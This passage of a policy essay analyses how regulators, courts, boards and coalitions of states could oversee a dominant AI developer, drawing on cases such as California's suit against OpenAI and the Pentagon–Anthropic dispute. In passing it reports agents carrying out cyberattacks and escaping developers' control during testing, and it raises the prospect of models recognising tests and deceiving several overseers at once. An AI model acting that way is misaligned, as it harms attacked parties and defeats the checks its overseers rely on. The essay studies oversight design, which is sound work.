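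Meta has largely obeyed the board's decisions on individual posts, but the board can only recommend changes to Meta's rules. On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on hateful conduct. In April the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily, outside its regular procedure, and without saying whether or how it had studied their effect on human rights. The board recommended that Meta assess the effects, but it could not suspend the new rules. A similar board at an AI developer might rule on individual misuses of a model but have no say over whether the developer builds the next one.

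Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts at a higher level of the company, its board. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors. They do not directly control any model, but the directors they elect can dismiss the chief executive.

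The weak point of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust, or its powers, without the trustees' consent. In a 2024 forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic had not published the size of that majority. The provision is defensible, since trustees who choose their own successors answer to almost nobody else. But shareholders are most likely to use it when the trustees want to do something expensive, which is also when the trust matters most. The trustees would also need the staff's support, as OpenAI's directors found when they fired Sam Altman in 2023.

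OpenAI now has a board that outsiders helped design. In October 2025 it turned its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because both states supervise the charity that controlled it, and each attached conditions:

- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
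- On safety and security, the directors must consider only the company's mission, and may not weigh shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's safety committee can require precautions, up to and including stopping the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend its board meetings.

Delaware also required that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors not sit on the company's board, a requirement that reflects how much the two boards overlapped. The condition on release would not clearly cover the hypothetical case, because the dangerous model stays inside the company.

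The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI wanted something from them. This fits Myerson's argument, which suggests that a leader accepts restraint most readily while he still needs support. But an overseer that uses up its leverage on a single bargain must find another way to enforce the terms. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks by its agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* named the foundation and the company as joint defendants and used the single name "OpenAI" for both. The state evidently did not think the foundation had held the company to account.

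### Regulators

A regulator does best on the questions of who appoints, removes and pays the overseer, because the developer normally controls none of these decisions. It can also issue orders, but their strength varies widely, and much of the American law is still only proposed.

| Law or proposal | Position at the start of December 2026 | What outsiders can do, or could |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Demand documents, test models, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, fine it up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
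| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Fine large developers up to $1 million per violation of their duties to publish safety plans and report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A state office receives safety disclosures and incident reports |
| Illinois's AI safety law | Audits begin in 2028 | Independent auditors check compliance every year |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026 | Nothing that a court would enforce |
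| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee, with a rewrite under way | License independent verifiers; suspend development that threatens an imminent catastrophe |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Order a slowdown or shutdown |
| California's expert recommendations | Published in November 2026; need legislation | Order an emergency shutdown; cap the use of AI to build AI |

The European powers are the widest that exist, but they are four months old, so they have no record to judge. They also apply to models that a company puts on the European market. The Act excludes research and development before that point, so it probably doesn't cover a model that its developer uses only to build a successor.

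The American proposals have the same gap. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for a regulator modelled on the FAA, with power to block or reverse the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks. The legislative proposal that Anthropic released with the essay limits that power to four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and calls for safeguards against political favouritism. It would require tests of whether a model could speed up dangerous research. But the regulator's power would apply to deployment, and a company can do a great deal with a model it never deploys.

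The AI Kill Switch Act might not even cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

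California's recommendations come closest to covering the hypothetical case. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked four experts to advise on the state's AI laws, and his administration released their report on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent tests during training and before release, and gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their own research and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Independent auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings.

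The proposed shutdown power is carefully designed. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that, to order a shutdown, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. A rich company can usually prolong a lawsuit, which would help it if the order had to wait for a ruling. Because the order would already apply, the developer would have a strong reason to want a quick hearing.

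None of this is law yet. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In Washington, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined changes on 19 November that would let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which is closer to the early intervention Fathom wanted. The original would have overridden state laws on audits and incident reports, but her version would keep stricter state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the full text. Politico reported that she might go ahead without her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

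Until Congress acts, the main federal arrangement is the White House Accord, whose signatories accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, so a signatory could drop its auditor without breaking any law.

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield made the most direct case for compulsion in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). They noted that the public knew of the summer's hacking incidents only because companies had disclosed them. Hadfield was also one of California's four experts, so the similarity between the state and federal designs is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

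Regulatory capture can begin before a regulator exists, when companies help shape the law. *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Rebecca Kern, a journalist who covers technology policy, said Anthropic and OpenAI had helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, and that a federal law modelled on them would therefore meet less resistance. This does not prove that the laws are weak. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, and companies know things about their models that legislators need to hear. The industry has also often lost legislative fights. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law this year although a trade group had asked him to veto it. Smaller companies sometimes contradict larger ones now, but a dominant developer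 would have no such rivals and would have more money for lobbying.

### Courts

Judges are the most independent of these overseers, and they can order almost anything the law allows. A developer that ignores a court order risks contempt, which can mean fines that grow daily or prison for the people responsible. But a court can act only after somebody with a legal claim brings a case, and that person usually needs evidence of harm.

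California's suit shows both how slowly outside enforcement can come and how far it can reach. The state sued on 16 November, 128 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, and Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the attacks. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The claims have not been tested in court. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office.

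Money is probably the least important remedy California seeks from OpenAI. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports a claim of $2,500 for each proven violation. The total would be $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices and wants a judge to order changes in how the company tests models.

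That last request is meant to prevent future harm. The state calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger the community, and a court can order someone to end a nuisance before it does more damage. Judges can also issue temporary orders within days if waiting would cause harm that money can't repair. In principle, a state could ask a judge to stop the successor project in the hypothetical case. But it would have to know about the project and, probably without technical staff, persuade the judge that an unfinished model is dangerous over the testimony of the company's experts.

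Full trials are slower still. The American government sued Google in October 2020 for illegally protecting its dominance in internet search. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024 and set remedies in September 2025, almost five years after the suit began. He declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

### The overseers compared

| Overseer | Who appoints it | Who can remove it | Who pays it | Who controls its information | What it can stop |
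|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators in 2026 | The developer chooses them | The developer, by ending the agreement | Varies; METR took no fee from Anthropic | Mostly the developer | Nothing |
| Auditors under California's proposal | The state licenses them and might assign them | The state, by revoking the licence | Developers, through fees | Auditors, if the law secures their access | Nothing themselves; officials could order a shutdown |
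| Resident nuclear inspectors | The NRC | The NRC | Plants, through compulsory fees | Inspectors, through unannounced access | The NRC can shut a reactor |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta chose the first co-chairs | Trustees, but not over its rulings | A trust that Meta funds | Mostly Meta | Decisions on individual posts |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | A large majority of shareholders can change the trust | Trustees hold no stake in the company | Mostly Anthropic | Nothing directly; it elects directors |
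| OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | The foundation's board | The foundation's board | The foundation, which owns part of the company | Mostly OpenAI | The release of a model |
| European Commission | EU governments and parliament | The European Parliament | The EU budget | Can demand documents and test models | Sale of a model in the EU |
| Courts | Governments or voters | Very hard to remove | Public funds | The parties to the case | Unlawful conduct, once somebody sues |

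The outside bodies closest to an AI developer's work today have the least power to stop it. Nuclear inspectors have both a permanent presence and real power, but that combination required a government agency backed by statute.

### What dominance changes

Fines are the most common penalty in these laws, and they are small compared with a dominant developer's income. Each maximum penalty can be calculated as a share of revenue for a hypothetical developer that takes in $100 billion a year.

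| Penalty | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 0.001% |
| Defying an ordinary order under the AI Kill Switch Act for 30 days | $60 million | 0.06% |
| Defying an emergency order under the same bill for 30 days | $600 million | 0.6% |
| The highest fine under the EU's rules | $3 billion | 3% |

In the simplified version of Feaver's model, an agent obeys if it would lose more than it gains by disobeying. By that test, these fines might achieve little. Suppose that finishing the successor is worth $20 billion to the developer, the chance of detection is 90%, and the chance of punishment after detection is 80%. Leaving honour aside, the penalty must exceed 20 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8), or about $27.8 billion. At $20 million a day, the fines would take nearly four years to reach that. A dominant developer could also recover some of the money by raising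 prices, because its customers have no alternative.

Legislators could raise fines that are too low. The more serious problem is that a state that depends on the developer might not impose them. After President Trump threatened in June 2025 to cancel SpaceX's contracts, his officials reviewed them and, according to the Wall Street Journal, found that most were vital to the Defense Department and NASA. A government that runs its cyber defences on one developer's model would similarly find that it needed the developer, probably during an emergency.

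A state may even protect a company from its other overseers. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, resigned on 12 November 2026 during an inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had reinstated him, after the president and vice president pressed the directors to do so, according to Lau and colleagues. The president was also close to Huang, so his motives are unclear, and Nvidia makes chips rather than models. Still, the board could legally have refused, and it gave way in less than a week. Governments also protect their companies abroad. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, Trump threatened to retaliate with trade measures.

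A dominant developer may become too important to shut down. In March 2013, US Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that the size of some banks made it difficult to prosecute them, because a criminal charge might damage the national or even the world economy. He later insisted that no bank was too big to prosecute. If hospitals, banks and power companies all ran on one developer's model, switching it off could do more harm in a day than the fault that prompted the order, and the developer would know that officials understood this.

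Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed framework, the *National AI Charter Act*, tries to deal with this in advance. The largest companies would need a federal charter that expires every ten years unless Congress renews it, so a company would have to persuade Congress to act to keep its charter. Broadband Breakfast explains that no company could own both the computing infrastructure and the AI systems that run on it. A separate owner of the computers could then carry out a shutdown order if the developer refused. The expiry date is less convincing, because Congress would find it very hard to refuse renewal to a company that half the economy relied on.

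But an overseer can order some work to stop without interrupting a service. In the hypothetical case, it could halt the successor project while the existing model went on answering customers, with no disruption to hospitals. The argument that a developer is too important to shut down is therefore much stronger for its current products than for its next one. The developer may claim that its current services depend on the new model, for instance because only that model can defend its systems against attack, and officials would need their own technical staff to judge that claim.

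### A limit on Boeing's production

In one case, an American aviation regulator restrained a company that its government depended on. Boeing is one of the country's largest exporters and a major supplier of military aircraft. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

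The FAA, which had been slow to learn about the earlier MAX crashes, grounded most aircraft of that version the next day and let them fly again after inspections. On 24 January it barred Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production, which it held at 38 aircraft a month. It also sent more inspectors into the factories and demanded a plan to improve quality. Michael Whitaker, the agency's head, admitted to senators that its earlier approach had been "too hands off". The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

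The limit restrained Boeing less at first than it might appear. Quality problems and a strike kept 737 deliveries to 265 in 2024, about 22 a month, and Boeing reached the limit of 38 a month only around the middle of 2025. After that, it had to convince the FAA before it could increase production.

A limit on output can be a better tool than a fine. In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations around the time of the accident, about 25 minutes of the company's 2024 revenue. If a 737 MAX brings in roughly $50 million, the four extra aircraft a month that the FAA later allowed are worth some $2.4 billion a year. The limit cost Boeing more as the company became able to build more aircraft, so it stayed effective without anyone having to revise it.

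Three features of aviation made the limit enforceable. Every aircraft needs a certificate before delivery, and since the crashes the FAA's own inspectors had signed the certificates for the MAX, so Boeing could not deliver aircraft secretly or in defiance of the FAA. Aircraft are also easy to count. Finally, the limit restricted growth without grounding the fleet, so airlines and passengers could tolerate it for nearly two years.

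An AI regulator could copy the last feature by limiting the computing power that a developer uses to train new models, or to run models that do AI research, while its existing products stay in service. Computing power is the nearest equivalent in AI to aircraft that can be counted, and California's proposal to cap recursive self-improvement could take this form. The other features are missing. No official has to approve a training run before it starts, and a developer that owns its data centres can divide its machines between products and research without anyone outside noticing. In 2026, Anthropic dropped a check of a similar division from METR's inquiry. To impose a limit, an overseer would first need meters of computing use that the developer could not adjust.

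Boeing also had a rival in Airbus and was recovering from a scandal, so it had to reassure customers as well as the regulator. The FAA acted only after an aircraft had broken open in flight, when few politicians would have taken Boeing's side. A regulator would have a weaker case and less political support against a dominant AI developer that had not yet had an accident.

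## Whether outside oversight only moves the concentration of power

An agency that could hold back a dominant AI developer raises the worry that it would use the developer to rule the country, which nobody feared when the FAA capped Boeing's output. Whoever can give the developer orders may be able to command its models, and the models might do the work of whole ministries. The sixth premise is that outsiders can compel obedience without becoming the new ruler. It fails if there is a *relocation of power*, in which the overseer acquires the concentrated power it was created to restrain.

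### Hobbes's regress

Thomas Hobbes gave this objection its classic form in *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of Those Things That Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, he listed the beliefs that he thought destroyed states, including the belief that the sovereign must obey the civil laws. Hobbes argued that if the laws stand above the sovereign, somebody must judge whether he has broken them and punish him if he has. That judge becomes a new sovereign, who by the same reasoning needs another judge, "and so continually without end".

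Hobbes argued that a judge with the power to punish a sovereign becomes the new sovereign. The same argument applies to a regulator that can dismiss the head of a dominant AI developer. The regulator holds final authority unless a court can punish it, in which case the court holds final authority and the same question arises about who checks the judges.

Hobbes opposed dividing power because he thought that "powers divided mutually destroy each other". He compared a government shared among three bodies to a man he had once seen with another man growing out of his side, and said a third man on the other side would have made the comparison exact. But he would not have left a dominant developer alone either. He listed monopolies that gather a country's wealth into a few private hands among the diseases of a commonwealth, and he likened corporations to worms in a man's entrails.

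The weak step in Hobbes's argument is the assumption that whoever can punish the sovereign in one matter outranks him in all of them. A court can fine a health minister for breaking a contract without running the hospitals. Since 1789, each branch of the American government has had final authority over some questions but not others. A follower of Hobbes could answer that such arrangements last only until a crisis forces people to decide who is in charge, and a check on a dominant developer has to work in a crisis. Hobbes's objection is therefore strong against an overseer with general authority over the developer and much weaker against one with a narrow power.

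### Guards in a circle

The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up the same regress in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He won the prize for founding mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that self-interested people produce a desired result. He argued that lawmakers design the game they want people to play, but people play a "true game" that also includes illegal moves. Enforcement succeeds if breaking the rules in the true game is less attractive than keeping them. A plan for overseeing an AI developer that assumes the inspector is honest describes only the lawmakers' game. In the true game, the developer can also hide a training run or bribe the inspector to keep quiet.

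Hurwicz thought an endless chain of corrupt guards was possible but not inevitable. Some rules can be enforced without guards, for example by spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Honest officials with enough power or respect, whom he called "intervenors", can discourage dishonesty below them, though he admitted they may be rare. Elections can also end the chain, because a supervisor whom voters can remove has a reason to keep the lower guards honest.

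Ambition, like honesty, can lead overseers to act against corruption. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Unelected judicial officials organised a sting and prosecuted the corrupt members. This advanced the officials' careers and protected them from blame.

His neatest answer to the regress is to arrange the guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. With AI, a regulator might watch the developer, a court might watch the regulator, and a legislature might watch how the court handles such cases and change the law. The developer would complete the circle by publicising or challenging government abuses.

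Hurwicz's argument requires that watching produce honest behaviour, and much of the difficulty in overseeing AI is in meeting that condition. Voters cannot remove a supervisor for something they never hear about, and overseers of AI companies often rely on secret evidence. A circle of guards also needs each guard to be strong enough to hurt the next one. If the regulator gains control of the developer's best models, the court and the legislature may no longer be strong enough to hurt the regulator.

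### Stopping and directing

Hobbes treated the power to punish as though whoever held it held every other power too. An overseer has the power to *stop* a developer if it can forbid a step the developer wants to take, and the power to *direct* the developer if it can choose what the developer does.

If an agency's only power is to halt the training of new models, a corrupt director could delay a useful medicine, ruin the company, or protect a rival that had paid her. She could not obtain a model, use it against her enemies, or order the company to build one. If a government can also demand any use of any model, a corrupt president could have the models search citizens' messages for opponents, over the company's objections. The government's power would be far more useful to a would-be tyrant, so it is also more likely to attract one.

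An agency that can halt a developer's work can use the threat of a halt to bargain for control over what the developer does. Suppose a halt costs the developer $50 million a day and could last 100 days. The developer would rather grant any favour that costs it less than $5 billion, such as giving the agency director's political party free use of its best model. Legislators can make this harder by listing the grounds for a halt, making each halt expire unless the agency justifies a renewal, and letting the developer appeal. They can also bar the agency from using the developer's models or accepting anything from the developer. California's proposed shutdown power has some of these limits.

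Stopping is not always safe either. If attackers already have a strong model and defenders are waiting for a better one, stopping helps the attackers.

### The defence department and Anthropic

In its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, claimed both powers, to cut the company off and to compel it. It was acting as a customer rather than as a safety regulator. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The last three court rulings in the table come from her order and from press reports.

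| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The department tells Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude |
| 9 January 2026 | Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, orders officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
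| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 26 March | Lin temporarily blocks the measures |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend a separate designation under another law |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the measures before her were unlawful |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the separate designation by two votes to one |

Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. At the February meeting, Hegseth said that if the company did not give way, he would designate it a risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

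Hastings-Woodhouse noted that that Act, read literally, lets the president control the distribution of supplies and facilities and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. A president might use it to monopolise computing power, which would in effect ban anyone else from training frontier models. She added that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

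The government's best argument concerned who should command the armed forces. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". American voters choose the commander-in-chief but not the executives of AI companies. Hobbes similarly thought a state was endangered by the belief that private people may judge right and wrong for themselves. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, also argued in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. He later said the company's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If Michael was right, a private company would have had a say in military operations as they happened.

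Amodei answered that his company did not make military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human supervision, and that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also gave uncontradicted evidence that it could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it, so the two limits existed only in the contract.

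Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had retreated from its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had used a law about sabotage by adversaries that did not cover Anthropic. The government's conduct also undermined its case. Days before calling the company a danger, Hegseth had proposed treating it as essential. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

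The appeals court in Washington considered a different law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. He accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), which is sympathetic to the department, reports that Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, so the two courts disagreed about the government's motives as well as applying different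 laws. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The rulings are easier to reconcile if they are read as judgements about power. The appeals court let the department remove Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Lin also thought the department was free to choose its suppliers. In March she wrote that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026). She objected to measures that went well beyond that, above all the order barring military contractors from dealing with Anthropic even in unrelated work. A boycott that wide could have let the department go beyond choosing its suppliers and force Anthropic to accept its terms.

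Neither court had to decide whether the government could have compelled Anthropic to supply an unrestricted model, a question that would be hard to avoid with a dominant developer. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. A department with only one possible supplier would have to accept the company's limits or override them. Both outcomes would be worse than anything that happened in 2026, because accepting the limits would give an unelected executive a real veto over the armed forces, and overriding them would leave the government with no supplier that could refuse it.

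The courts were an effective but hesitant third party. Lin's temporary order came 27 days after the president's, and her final ruling took 181 days. In April, in a passage SupplyChainBrain quotes, the appeals court had weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war. Judges are most reluctant to overrule a government in an emergency, which is also when a government is most likely to want control of a developer's models.

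### Collusion

An overseer and a developer may be more dangerous to everyone else if they stop quarrelling. The government might get unrestricted use of a model while the developer gets lenient inspections, and neither would then have a reason to go to court.

Jean Tirole analysed bargains of this kind in "Hierarchies and Bureaucracies" (1986). In his model, an employer hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the worker wants to conceal, such as how easy the job is, and can hide the proof but can't forge it. The worker will pay the supervisor to hide it. To prevent this, the employer must either reward the supervisor at least as much for reporting the proof as the worker would pay to hide it, or reduce what the worker gains from the secret.

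Suppose a developer would lose $5 billion if its overseer reported a fault, so it would pay up to that much to prevent the report. Suppose also that a bribe loses 40% of its value because the overseer has to take it secretly, as a future job or a favour to a relative. A $5 billion bribe is then worth $3 billion to the overseer, and the public would have to offer more than that for an honest report. No government pays inspectors on that scale. If the overseer is a department that wants to use the developer's models, the bribe could be access to them, which may lose no value.

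Dividing oversight between regulators can make collusion harder. In "Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior" (1999), Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort compared a single regulator who learns everything about a company with two who each learn only part of it. Because neither of the two knows what the other has found, neither knows how much its silence is worth to the company, so the public can keep them honest with smaller rewards.

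A simplified example shows part of the effect. Three overseers each have an independent 70% chance of finding the fault. If one finds it and sells her silence, the fault stays hidden only if the other two miss it, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Her silence is therefore worth $450 million, which is 9% of the full $5 billion.

This is still a lot of money, and the protection depends on the other two being honest. If both have sold their silence, the third overseer's silence is worth the whole $5 billion again. The protection also depends on the three not bargaining together. If all three agencies answer to one minister and the minister makes the deal, they amount to a single overseer.

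### Several overseers with a veto

If the overseer is split into parts, those parts may disagree. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. He argued that change generally becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their aims move further apart.

Suppose a rule lets a developer spend 40% of its computing power on research done by AI, and three bodies must all agree to any change. Their preferred figures are 10%, 20% and 30%, and each will accept any figure closer to its own than the present 40%. The body that wants 30% will accept anything between 20% and 40%. The other two will also accept everything in that range, so a cut is possible. Adding a fourth body that wants 25% would not change which cuts are possible, because it would accept all of them.

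If the developer also has a veto and wants 60%, it will block any reduction below 40% while the others block any increase, so the rule will stay at 40% however dangerous that turns out to be.

Each additional veto among a developer's overseers makes the default outcome harder to change. This helps the developer if the law lets it proceed until its overseers agree to stop it, but helps restrain the developer if it needs their approval before proceeding.

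Suppose three independent overseers each miss 30% of harmful steps and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones. If any of them can block a step, a harmful one passes only when all three miss it, with probability 0.3³ = 2.7%. A safe step passes only when nobody objects, with probability 0.9³ = 72.9%, so the overseers block 27.1% of safe steps. The last column below uses the invented values from the earlier example of an overseer that approves blindly. In that example, 19 out of 20 proposals are each worth 60 to the public and the other does damage of 2,000.

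| Rule | Harmful steps that pass | Safe steps blocked | Average value of a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 30% | 10% | 21 |
| Any one of three can block | 2.7% | 27.1% | 39 |
| Two of three must agree to block | 21.6% | 2.8% | 34 |
| All three must agree to block | 65.7% | 0.1% | −9 |

Letting any one overseer block work is the best of these rules when the potential harm is this severe. But it also stops more than a quarter of the useful work. The developer will complain about that regularly, while the public won't see the disasters the rule prevents. Requiring all three overseers to agree before blocking is worse than having one overseer, so adding overseers without deciding who may block can reduce protection.

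The 2.7% figure also assumes that the overseers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in some share of cases all three rely on the same evidence and reach the same judgement, right or wrong, and that they judge independently in the rest.

| Share of cases with a common judgement | Harmful steps that pass if any overseer can block | Safe steps blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 27.1% |
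| 10% | 5.4% | 25.4% |
| 50% | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| All | 30% | 10% |

If three overseers share a judgement in only one case in ten, twice as many harmful steps get through as when they always judge independently. If they always share a judgement, they are no better than one overseer.

Outside overseers are likely to share many errors. They may use the same public tests, hire from the same small group of researchers, and read the same documents from the developer. A model that has learned to recognise a test could deceive all of them at once. If they all use the same AI model to read the records, they will all miss what it misses. Using different methods would help more than having several overseers who work the same way. One overseer might study the inside of the model, another might interview staff, and a third might compare the company's electricity use with its declared training runs.

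### The dilemma

An overseer strong enough to restrain a dominant developer by itself is the obvious target for anyone who wants the developer's power, and there may be nobody who can correct it. Several overseers who can each block the developer are harder to corrupt and less likely to miss problems. But they are also rival centres of power outside the developer, and they bring back the delays, leaks and divided blame that come with having rival centres inside it.

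The dilemma is less severe if there are several overseers whose only power is to refuse a few irreversible steps a year, because none of them can then order anyone to do anything. But this arrangement is inconsistent with the claim that pluralism is unnecessary. If the largest decisions need pluralism, it is fair to ask whether it should come from outside the developer or from inside, where people know more and can refuse to carry out an order.

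### A coalition of states

Some writers would solve the problem by putting several governments in charge. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide what its AI obeys. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project might gain enough of an advantage to disarm other powers and prevent them from building their own AGI.

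Forethought believed a private company was the least likely kind of project to reach that position, because its government could watch it and take it over. But it also thought company boards were poorly suited to restraining political power. A chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once the AI could do what he needed. Forethought therefore preferred a project that several democracies govern together, so that if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

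Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes how such a coalition might work, based on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

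The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone and block any major one. Any four of the other eight founders could also block a major decision. But the draft treaty does not list letting a model build its successor as a major decision, so the United States could approve that alone unless the project's safety policy, which would need two-thirds of the votes, forbade it. Forethought expected that the United States would not join with less influence.

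The design makes it easier for the founding countries to stop the project than to direct it. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, and each founder would hold one part of the encrypted model, so that no country could run a stolen copy alone. But if each of nine countries independently objected to 10% of safe steps, at least one would want to stop 61% of them, though a government would probably use a kill switch less readily than a committee refuses an application. Forethought conceded that the United States might not accept the switches, and suggested that each founder might instead be able to destroy only its own share of the chips. Splitting the model protects a stored copy, but the computers running the model need all of it, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States.

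The coalition would check its members better than it would check itself. Its members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project, and countries that defied the project would lose all trade in AI. Outsiders would then have little power to correct the coalition, and the only real check on it would be internal pluralism among governments, meaning the members' ability to obstruct one another.

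Forethought wanted the arrangement to be temporary, lasting until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first. A deadline works only if the project loses its powers when the members fail to agree on a replacement. If the old terms continue by default, any member that likes them can keep them by refusing every alternative. Forethought favoured the coalition only tentatively. It worried about bureaucracy and that the coalition might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would, and it had become more hesitant since first writing the proposal.

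### One project with a narrow job

Another proposal would combine a single project with more than five competing private companies that adapt and sell its models. The law would limit the project almost entirely to training the underlying models and testing them for catastrophic dangers, so it could not charge the public monopoly prices or spend monopoly profits on lobbying.

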